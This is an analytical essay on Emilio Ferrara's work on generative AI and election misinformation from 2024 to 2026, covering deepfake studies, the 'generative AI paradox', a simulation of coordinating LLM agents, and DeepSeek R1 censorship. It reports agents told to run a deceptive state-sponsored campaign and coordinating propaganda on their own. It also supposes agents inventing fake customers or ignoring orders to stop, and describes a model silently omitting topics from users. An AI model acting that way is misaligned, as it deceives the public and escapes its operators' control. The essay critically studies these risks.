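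Fifteen of the 34 had the same sentence in their profiles, inviting people who were "tired of fake news" to click a link. A language model could have varied the wording in seconds, so either these operators had little use for AI beyond pictures, or the ones who used it well went undetected. The researchers lean towards the second explanation, because they had set their method to avoid wrongly accusing anyone and expected to have found only a small part of the coordinated activity.

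The network's reach is also uncertain. Luceri said users shared the websites it promoted thousands of times a day, but the YouTube channel the profiles linked to had only a little over 30,000 views. Lee's headline calls the operation a threat to the election, which is a strong claim to make about 34 accounts, eight of which were already suspended.

### "Unprecedented threat"

Ferrara's strongest public statement appeared on 22 October 2024 in *Trust in voting*, a USC alert offering experts to reporters. He said generative AI "poses an unprecedented threat" to the information ecosystem, and so might also harm society and fair democratic debate online. He warned that if adversaries with enough motivation and resources used it in influence campaigns, it could have "potentially catastrophic effects" on close elections. He advised people to approach any unverified or sensational story with "default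 skepticism".

Ferrara limited his warning about elections to close races and to adversaries with both motive and resources, and even then he said only that the effects "could" happen and were "potentially" catastrophic. USC's heading for his entry, "Generative AI takes misinformation to new extremes", includes none of these qualifications. In the same alert, his colleague Kristina Lerman took a different view, arguing that misinformation gets its power from the emotions it stirs rather than from its factual content. If she is right, a more realistic fake doesn't necessarily do more damage.

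Others were less worried. In the same month, the R Street Institute's *Voters Should Prepare for AI Deepfakes Targeting Election Process* described deepfakes of candidates as few and of little consequence so far, but warned that fakes could still cast doubt on the voting itself.

In October 2024, The Christian Science Monitor interviewed Ferrara about what USC Viterbi's *How AI deepfakes test voter confidence and election integrity* (2024) calls "the incredible volume of ai-generated data this election cycle". On election day, 5 November, he told The Hill (*Rapid spread of election disinformation stokes alarm*) that he was seeing new forms of manipulation, including generative AI and mock news websites. But he thought the most important change was "perhaps" that campaigns now spanned "the entire media ecosystem online", whereas in 2016 and 2020 they had kept to one main platform.

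The article's own examples support that remark more than the alarm about AI. One is a video of supposed Haitian immigrants voting illegally in Georgia, which intelligence agencies traced to Russian actors. Another is a fake CNN graphic showing Kamala Harris ahead in Texas, which reportedly got millions of views. The Hill doesn't say that AI produced either, and anyone with basic editing software could have made the graphic.

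### What AI fakes did in 2024

The most direct test of the forecast is *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2024). They examined every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections around the world. For each, they asked whether the maker meant to deceive anyone and, if so, what a similar fake would have cost without AI.

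They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. For example, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to talk to voters, and journalists in Venezuela used AI presenters to avoid government reprisals. Of the 39 deceptive cases, four were financial scams and 35 were attempts at political deception.

All of the deceptive fakes could have been made without AI, by hiring a video editor or a voice actor for no more than a few hundred dollars each. In the best-known American case, a call in a cloned version of Biden's voice told New Hampshire voters not to vote in the primary. The call was a fixed recording, so an impersonator could have recorded it. Kapoor and Narayanan also cite a count by the News Literacy Project, which found that "cheap fakes", made with ordinary editing or taken out of context, were seven times as common as AI-generated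 content in misinformation about the US election.

They attribute this to demand. People seek out stories that fit what they already believe and don't examine them closely, so a crude fake works about as well as a polished one. Reaching people who disagree is much harder, and AI does little to help with that because, in their view, the bottleneck is distribution and AI only makes production cheaper.

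Other research has found similar results. Research reported by WashU found that political deepfake videos are no more deceptive than other fake news. *Don't Panic Yet*, a review of the evidence on generative AI and elections, concludes that tailoring political messages with AI has had limited effect and that voters' social and personal circumstances matter more than AI content. The Brennan Center, which takes the danger more seriously, also writes that nobody has identified a "direct, quantifiable impact on election outcomes".

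### How Ferrara could answer

Ferrara warned that a catastrophe could happen, so a year without one doesn't refute the warning. But he gave no probability and named no result that would have counted against him, which makes the warning less informative. The first half of his statement also described the present. A threat that is already "unprecedented" ought to produce fakes that were hard to make before, and Kapoor and Narayanan found none in the database.

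He has a better reply about scale. A few hundred dollars is not much for one video, but at a hypothetical $200 each, a thousand different videos would cost $200,000, and AI would cut most of that. Kapoor and Narayanan priced the fakes one at a time, so their estimate is of little use for judging campaigns that need thousands of them. They would answer that extra fakes compete for the same audience. Ferrara's 2023 paper suggests a response to that too, since a language model can also run the accounts that spread the material. The Russian bot farm shows that at least one operator was trying to use AI this way.

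The WIRED database would probably miss a campaign of this kind because it records cases that somebody noticed, and journalists are more likely to notice a fake video of a president than ten thousand unremarkable posts. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the database may be missing many entries, although a similar list from the German Marshall Fund, which started earlier, had only 133 entries. Ferrara could still be right about hidden campaigns, but the gap in the data is no reason to think that they were large.

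Ferrara had warned about harm to fair debate as well as to votes. In August 2024 Trump falsely claimed that Harris had used AI to fake the crowd at one of her rallies. *Apocalypse later?* (Jackson and Conroy, 2024) opens its account of AI in the campaign with this episode. No deepfake was involved, and some people found the accusation plausible only because deepfakes exist. Kapoor and Narayanan call this a real danger but leave it out of their analysis. Ferrara took it up in his next work, on the "generative AI paradox".

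Events since 2024 have slightly weakened the argument about distribution. In October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated accused the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* (2026), AI tools from Google and Microsoft then repeated the video's false claims. AI therefore helped to spread the story as well as, probably, to make it, and people who heard it from a chatbot may not have been looking for claims that matched their politics.

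Researchers are also measuring effects other than changed votes. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) discusses a Clemson University study that followed fabricated Russian stories about Ukraine's president from social media into Google searches, to see whether they changed what people talked about. According to *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026), it was still an open question in October 2026 whether such campaigns change public opinion, even though AI can now increase their quantity and improve their quality.

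## 2025 and 2026: AI agents and the loss of trust in evidence

For most of 2024, Ferrara warned that people would believe fakes. In November he added the opposite worry, that they would stop believing genuine evidence. He called this the "generative AI paradox" in *What Are The Risks of Living in a GenAI Synthetic Reality?* (Ferrara, 2024). The preprint, another memo from his election project, is mostly about AI that could give each person a tailored and distorted picture of the world. The paradox appears only in the last sentence, which describes a society that comes to assume that digital content is fake and that only what people witness directly is real.

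By January 2026 he had made it the main argument of a longer paper, *The Generative AI Paradox*, in which he writes that societies may "rationally" discount digital evidence altogether (Ferrara, 2026). Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 recordings of officials taking bribes circulate in a year and 2 of them are fake. Someone who believes them all is wrong twice. If forgers then add 300 fakes that look just as real, about three in four recordings are fake, and anyone who can't tell them apart will be right more often by doubting each one. But that person also dismisses the 98 genuine recordings, which benefits the guilty officials.

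The argument assumes that viewers have only the recording to judge by. If they know that a reliable newspaper filmed it, the number of fakes elsewhere matters much less. But someone has to verify the source, and Ferrara calls the added cost and delay an "epistemic tax".

He made a similar point in an interview about technology's effect on democracy, published by the Association for Computing Machinery, a society for computer scientists. According to the summary in USC Information Sciences Institute's *ISI in the Media*, he warned that generative AI in misinformation campaigns may eventually erode trust in democratic institutions.

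### The four layers of synthetic reality

The 2026 paper sets the paradox within a broader account of "synthetic reality". Ferrara uses this term for situations in which AI produces the evidence, the people who vouch for it and the conversation around it, so that each makes the others more believable. He divides it into four layers, and one of his own cases, a fraud that Hong Kong police described in early 2024, shows how they build on each other:

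1. Synthetic content is AI-made text, images, sound or video. The fraudsters used publicly available recordings to fabricate video and voices.
2. Synthetic identity is content that passes for a particular person. An employee took the figures on the screen for senior colleagues.
3. Synthetic interaction is dialogue that responds to its target. The fraudsters staged a group video meeting and followed it with instructions.
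4. The institutional layer consists of procedures that rely on evidence. The company's controls in effect accepted a familiar face and voice as proof of authority, and the employee sent large sums to several accounts.

Ferrara's third layer, AI that adapts to the victim's answers, fits this case least well because the fraudsters may have done the adapting themselves.

His main remedy, which addresses the fourth layer, is for institutions to rely on secure procedures instead of on whether something looks authentic. For instance, they could confirm a large transfer through a separate channel. This is more practical than most of the defences he listed in 2023 because it works even against a perfect fake and doesn't need the forger's cooperation. It is also better advice than the "default skepticism" he recommended in October 2024, because general suspicion is part of the problem if the paradox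 is right. The 2026 paper instead recommends "calibrated skepticism" in high-stakes situations.

### What Ferrara argues and what he measures

Ferrara's evidence is a "case bank" of five kinds of incident: the Hong Kong fraud, the cloned Biden call, sexual deepfakes of a celebrity, AI-made expense receipts, and malware hidden in AI models on a file-sharing site. He chose them for variety and says they are not a complete count. He collected no data for the paper.

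All five cases involve fakes or tampered files that got past people or their checks. None shows people rejecting genuine evidence, which is what the paradox predicts. The receipts come closest, since companies are replacing quick human inspection with software and cross-checks, and honest employees bear some of the burden. This illustrates the epistemic tax, but it doesn't show that anyone has given up on digital evidence. Trump's claim that Harris had faked her rally crowd would have been a better example of the paradox, although it is weak evidence of how many people believed him.

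Ferrara makes four predictions that researchers could test. He expects people to rely more on authenticated channels, corrections to take longer and reach fewer of the people who saw the falsehood, institutions to spend more on verification, and public figures to dismiss real evidence as fake more often. This is an improvement on his 2024 warning, for which he named no result that would count against it. But he gives no dates or amounts, and the first prediction could come true because his remedies were working. The most direct test would be to show people genuine footage every year and record whether fewer of them believe it. He proposes measuring people's susceptibility to manipulation, among other things, but not their belief in genuine footage.

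### The agent simulation

Ferrara also co-wrote *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI might run a whole influence operation. The team built a simulated social network modelled on X and filled it with AI agents, which are language models that take a series of actions towards a goal, here posting, replying, re-sharing and following.

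The main simulations had 50 agents, all running on Llama 3.3 70B, a freely available model well behind the best of 2026. Ten were operators with instructions to promote a political candidate and a hashtag that only they knew at the start. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 election. Half of these held views in line with the campaign and half opposed it. Each simulation lasted 50 rounds, and the researchers ran three conditions ten times each:

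- In the first, the operators knew the campaign's goal but not who else was working on it.
- In the second, their instructions also named their teammates.
- In the third, they also met privately every five rounds to review their results. Each proposed three ideas, and a separate agent compiled the five most popular into a plan.

| Measure | Goal only | Teammates named | Joint planning |
|---|---|---|---|
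| Share of operators' re-shares that went to other operators | 83% | 96% | 95% |
| Density of ties among operators (0 to 1) | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Similarity of operators' posts (1 = identical) | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Overlap in what operators re-shared (1 = identical) | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Re-shares by ordinary users per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments by ordinary users per operator post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

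Orlando and colleagues conclude that "simply revealing" who shares an agent's goal produces nearly as much coordination as joint planning. The first two rows support this, but the next two support it only weakly, because naming teammates produced a fifth of the total increase in the similarity of posts and three-eighths of the increase in overlapping re-shares. The figures in the last two rows may not include the later runs, because they match the preprint exactly, and Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) had run each condition only three times by then.

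A bigger problem is that the second condition gave the operators orders to coordinate as well as names. Its instructions, printed in the paper's appendix, state that they "must actively coordinate" with the accounts listed and that "Coordination is not optional". Yet the main text describes the three conditions as differing only in the information available to the agents. The experiment therefore shows that agents can coordinate without meetings when they have orders to work together and a list of whom to work with. This is useful to know, but less surprising than coordination arising from knowing the names alone.

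The first condition is better evidence of unprompted coordination. Each operator could re-share posts from 49 other accounts, nine of them run by fellow operators, so about 18% of re-shares would have gone to teammates if operators had chosen accounts at random. In fact, 83% did. The task partly explains this, because the agents had to amplify a hashtag that at first appeared only in each other's posts.

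The researchers also ran a larger simulation with 500 agents, including 100 operators, and again found more coordination in the second and third conditions than in the first. In both versions, a fifth of the accounts belonged to the campaign, a far larger share than in real operations, and no platform moderated or suspended them. The "ordinary users" were also language models, so their re-shares aren't evidence of how people would respond. Orlando and colleagues therefore present the results as a comparison between conditions, not an estimate of real-world impact.

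USC's publicity was less restrained. Its release, *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026), opens by describing a flood of posts before an election, organized "without a single human being in the loop". It quotes warnings from Luca Luceri, who said "this is not a future threat", and from Jinyi Ye, a doctoral student whom Luceri and Ferrara supervise, but it does not quote Ferrara. The Washington Times (2026) was more careful than the release's opening, reporting that the study took place entirely in simulation and that the agents needed no human direction "once a bad actor has set the goal".

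### Whether this is still misuse

That qualification matters for Ferrara's account of AI risk, in which people do harm with AI's help. The simulated campaign fits that account. The researchers told each operator that it was "state-sponsored" and part of an influence campaign, so although the agents chose whom to re-share and what to write, they were carrying out a deceptive plan that somebody had given them.

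The misuse account would fit less well if the person's aim were harmless and the agents came up with the deception. For example, a company might ask its agents to make a product popular and find that they had invented hundreds of satisfied customers. It would also fit less well if agents continued a campaign after its owner had told them to stop. Orlando and colleagues tested neither situation. Their study is evidence that AI can do campaign work that used to require people, but it gives no reason to think that agents will start campaigns of their own.

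Coordination may also expose such networks. In the joint-planning condition, the overlap in what operators re-shared was about three times that among ordinary users (0.35 against 0.11). Ferrara had recommended looking for such patterns in 2023, and Ballon reports that the researchers recommend that platforms do the same. They did not test this approach on agents instructed to avoid detection, though a real operator would presumably give such instructions.

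### Censorship built into a model

Ferrara has also studied harm that users do not cause. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) tested R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, made by the Chinese company DeepSeek. In February and March 2025, they asked R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from an archive of articles censored in China. They also gave it 20 topics unrelated to Chinese politics, such as the Maui wildfires.

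R1 gave no answer on 12 of the sensitive topics (1.9%), returning either an error message or a blank. On another 72 (about 11%), the reasoning mentioned the topic but the answer contained none of its key terms. Neither happened with the 20 comparison topics. The second kind of censorship is harder to notice, because a user who sees only the answer may take it for a poor reply.

Qiu and colleagues then looked for subtler omissions. They gave R1's reasoning to V3, another DeepSeek model, treated V3's answer as what R1 should have written, and compared the two. Words such as "government", "objective" and "transparency" were often missing from R1's answers. This part of the study is weaker because two models can word an answer differently for reasons other than censorship, and V3 is itself censored. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) tested V3 on 10,030 prompts of a kind that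 R1 tends to censor, and V3 censored about 13% of them. Qiu and colleagues' comparison could therefore miss omissions that both models make.

Qiu and colleagues worry that the censorship will spread, since anyone can download R1 and build it into another product without knowing what it leaves out. They can't confirm this from their own test because they used DeepSeek's online service, where a separate filter could have removed some answers. But they report that Naseh and colleagues found a much higher rate of censorship in smaller models derived from R1, which suggests that at least some of it carries over.

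If the omissions are deliberate, the model is working as its developer or the Chinese state intends, and the person misled is its own user. This is hard to describe as misuse in Ferrara's earlier sense, since the user has no bad intent, and it isn't a case of AI escaping control either. Ferrara's 2023 paper had mentioned authoritarian censorship as a possible use of generative AI, and here he and his co-authors measured an example of it.

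### Influence operations in 2026

Ferrara also continued to comment on ordinary bots. The Wall Street Journal interviewed him about an increase in coordinated bot attacks for an article on brands caught up in culture wars, according to the USC Information Sciences Institute. *(Don’t) Blame it on the Bots*, a blog post by Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, cautions that focusing on bots alone oversimplifies such episodes and hides why a complaint appeals to real people. The two views are compatible, since bots can amplify a dispute that people started.

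Bots were also used in the campaign before the US midterm elections of November 2026. Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) summarizes a Bloomberg investigation into AI-made clips on X in which Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher appeared to attack Democrats. Russian operators used bots to inflate the clips' view counts. Generative AI had made the videos cheap to make, but the operators still had to fake an audience, which fits Kapoor and Narayanan's argument that distribution is the bottleneck. The inflated view counts are therefore poor evidence of how many people watched.

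Drozdiak (2026), in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, reported for Bloomberg that US adversaries had also used tools such as ChatGPT and Claude to plan large propaganda campaigns abroad. It was unclear in mid-October whether they were doing so for the midterms. In the cases she describes, people choose the target and AI helps them reach it, as Ferrara's misuse account would predict. These cases are not evidence that self-organizing networks like the simulated one are already operating.

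The effect of these campaigns is less clear. DiResta's review left open whether they change public opinion. The Clemson University study looked for a different effect from false stories about Ukraine's president, which came from a Russian campaign known as Storm-1516. Jackson and Hendrix write that Russian operations now rarely try to change what people believe and instead try to change what they talk about. If so, the general disbelief that Ferrara fears would offer little protection, because people can search for and argue about a story they doubt.

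The fake video of James Talarico bears more directly on Ferrara's argument about verification. Jessica Brandt, who formerly directed the US intelligence centre that tracks foreign influence, links the video to Russia in a piece for the Council on Foreign Relations. She argues that chatbots can give a false story more credibility than any social media post could. A voter who doubted the video and asked Google's or Microsoft's AI tools about it might have been told it was true.
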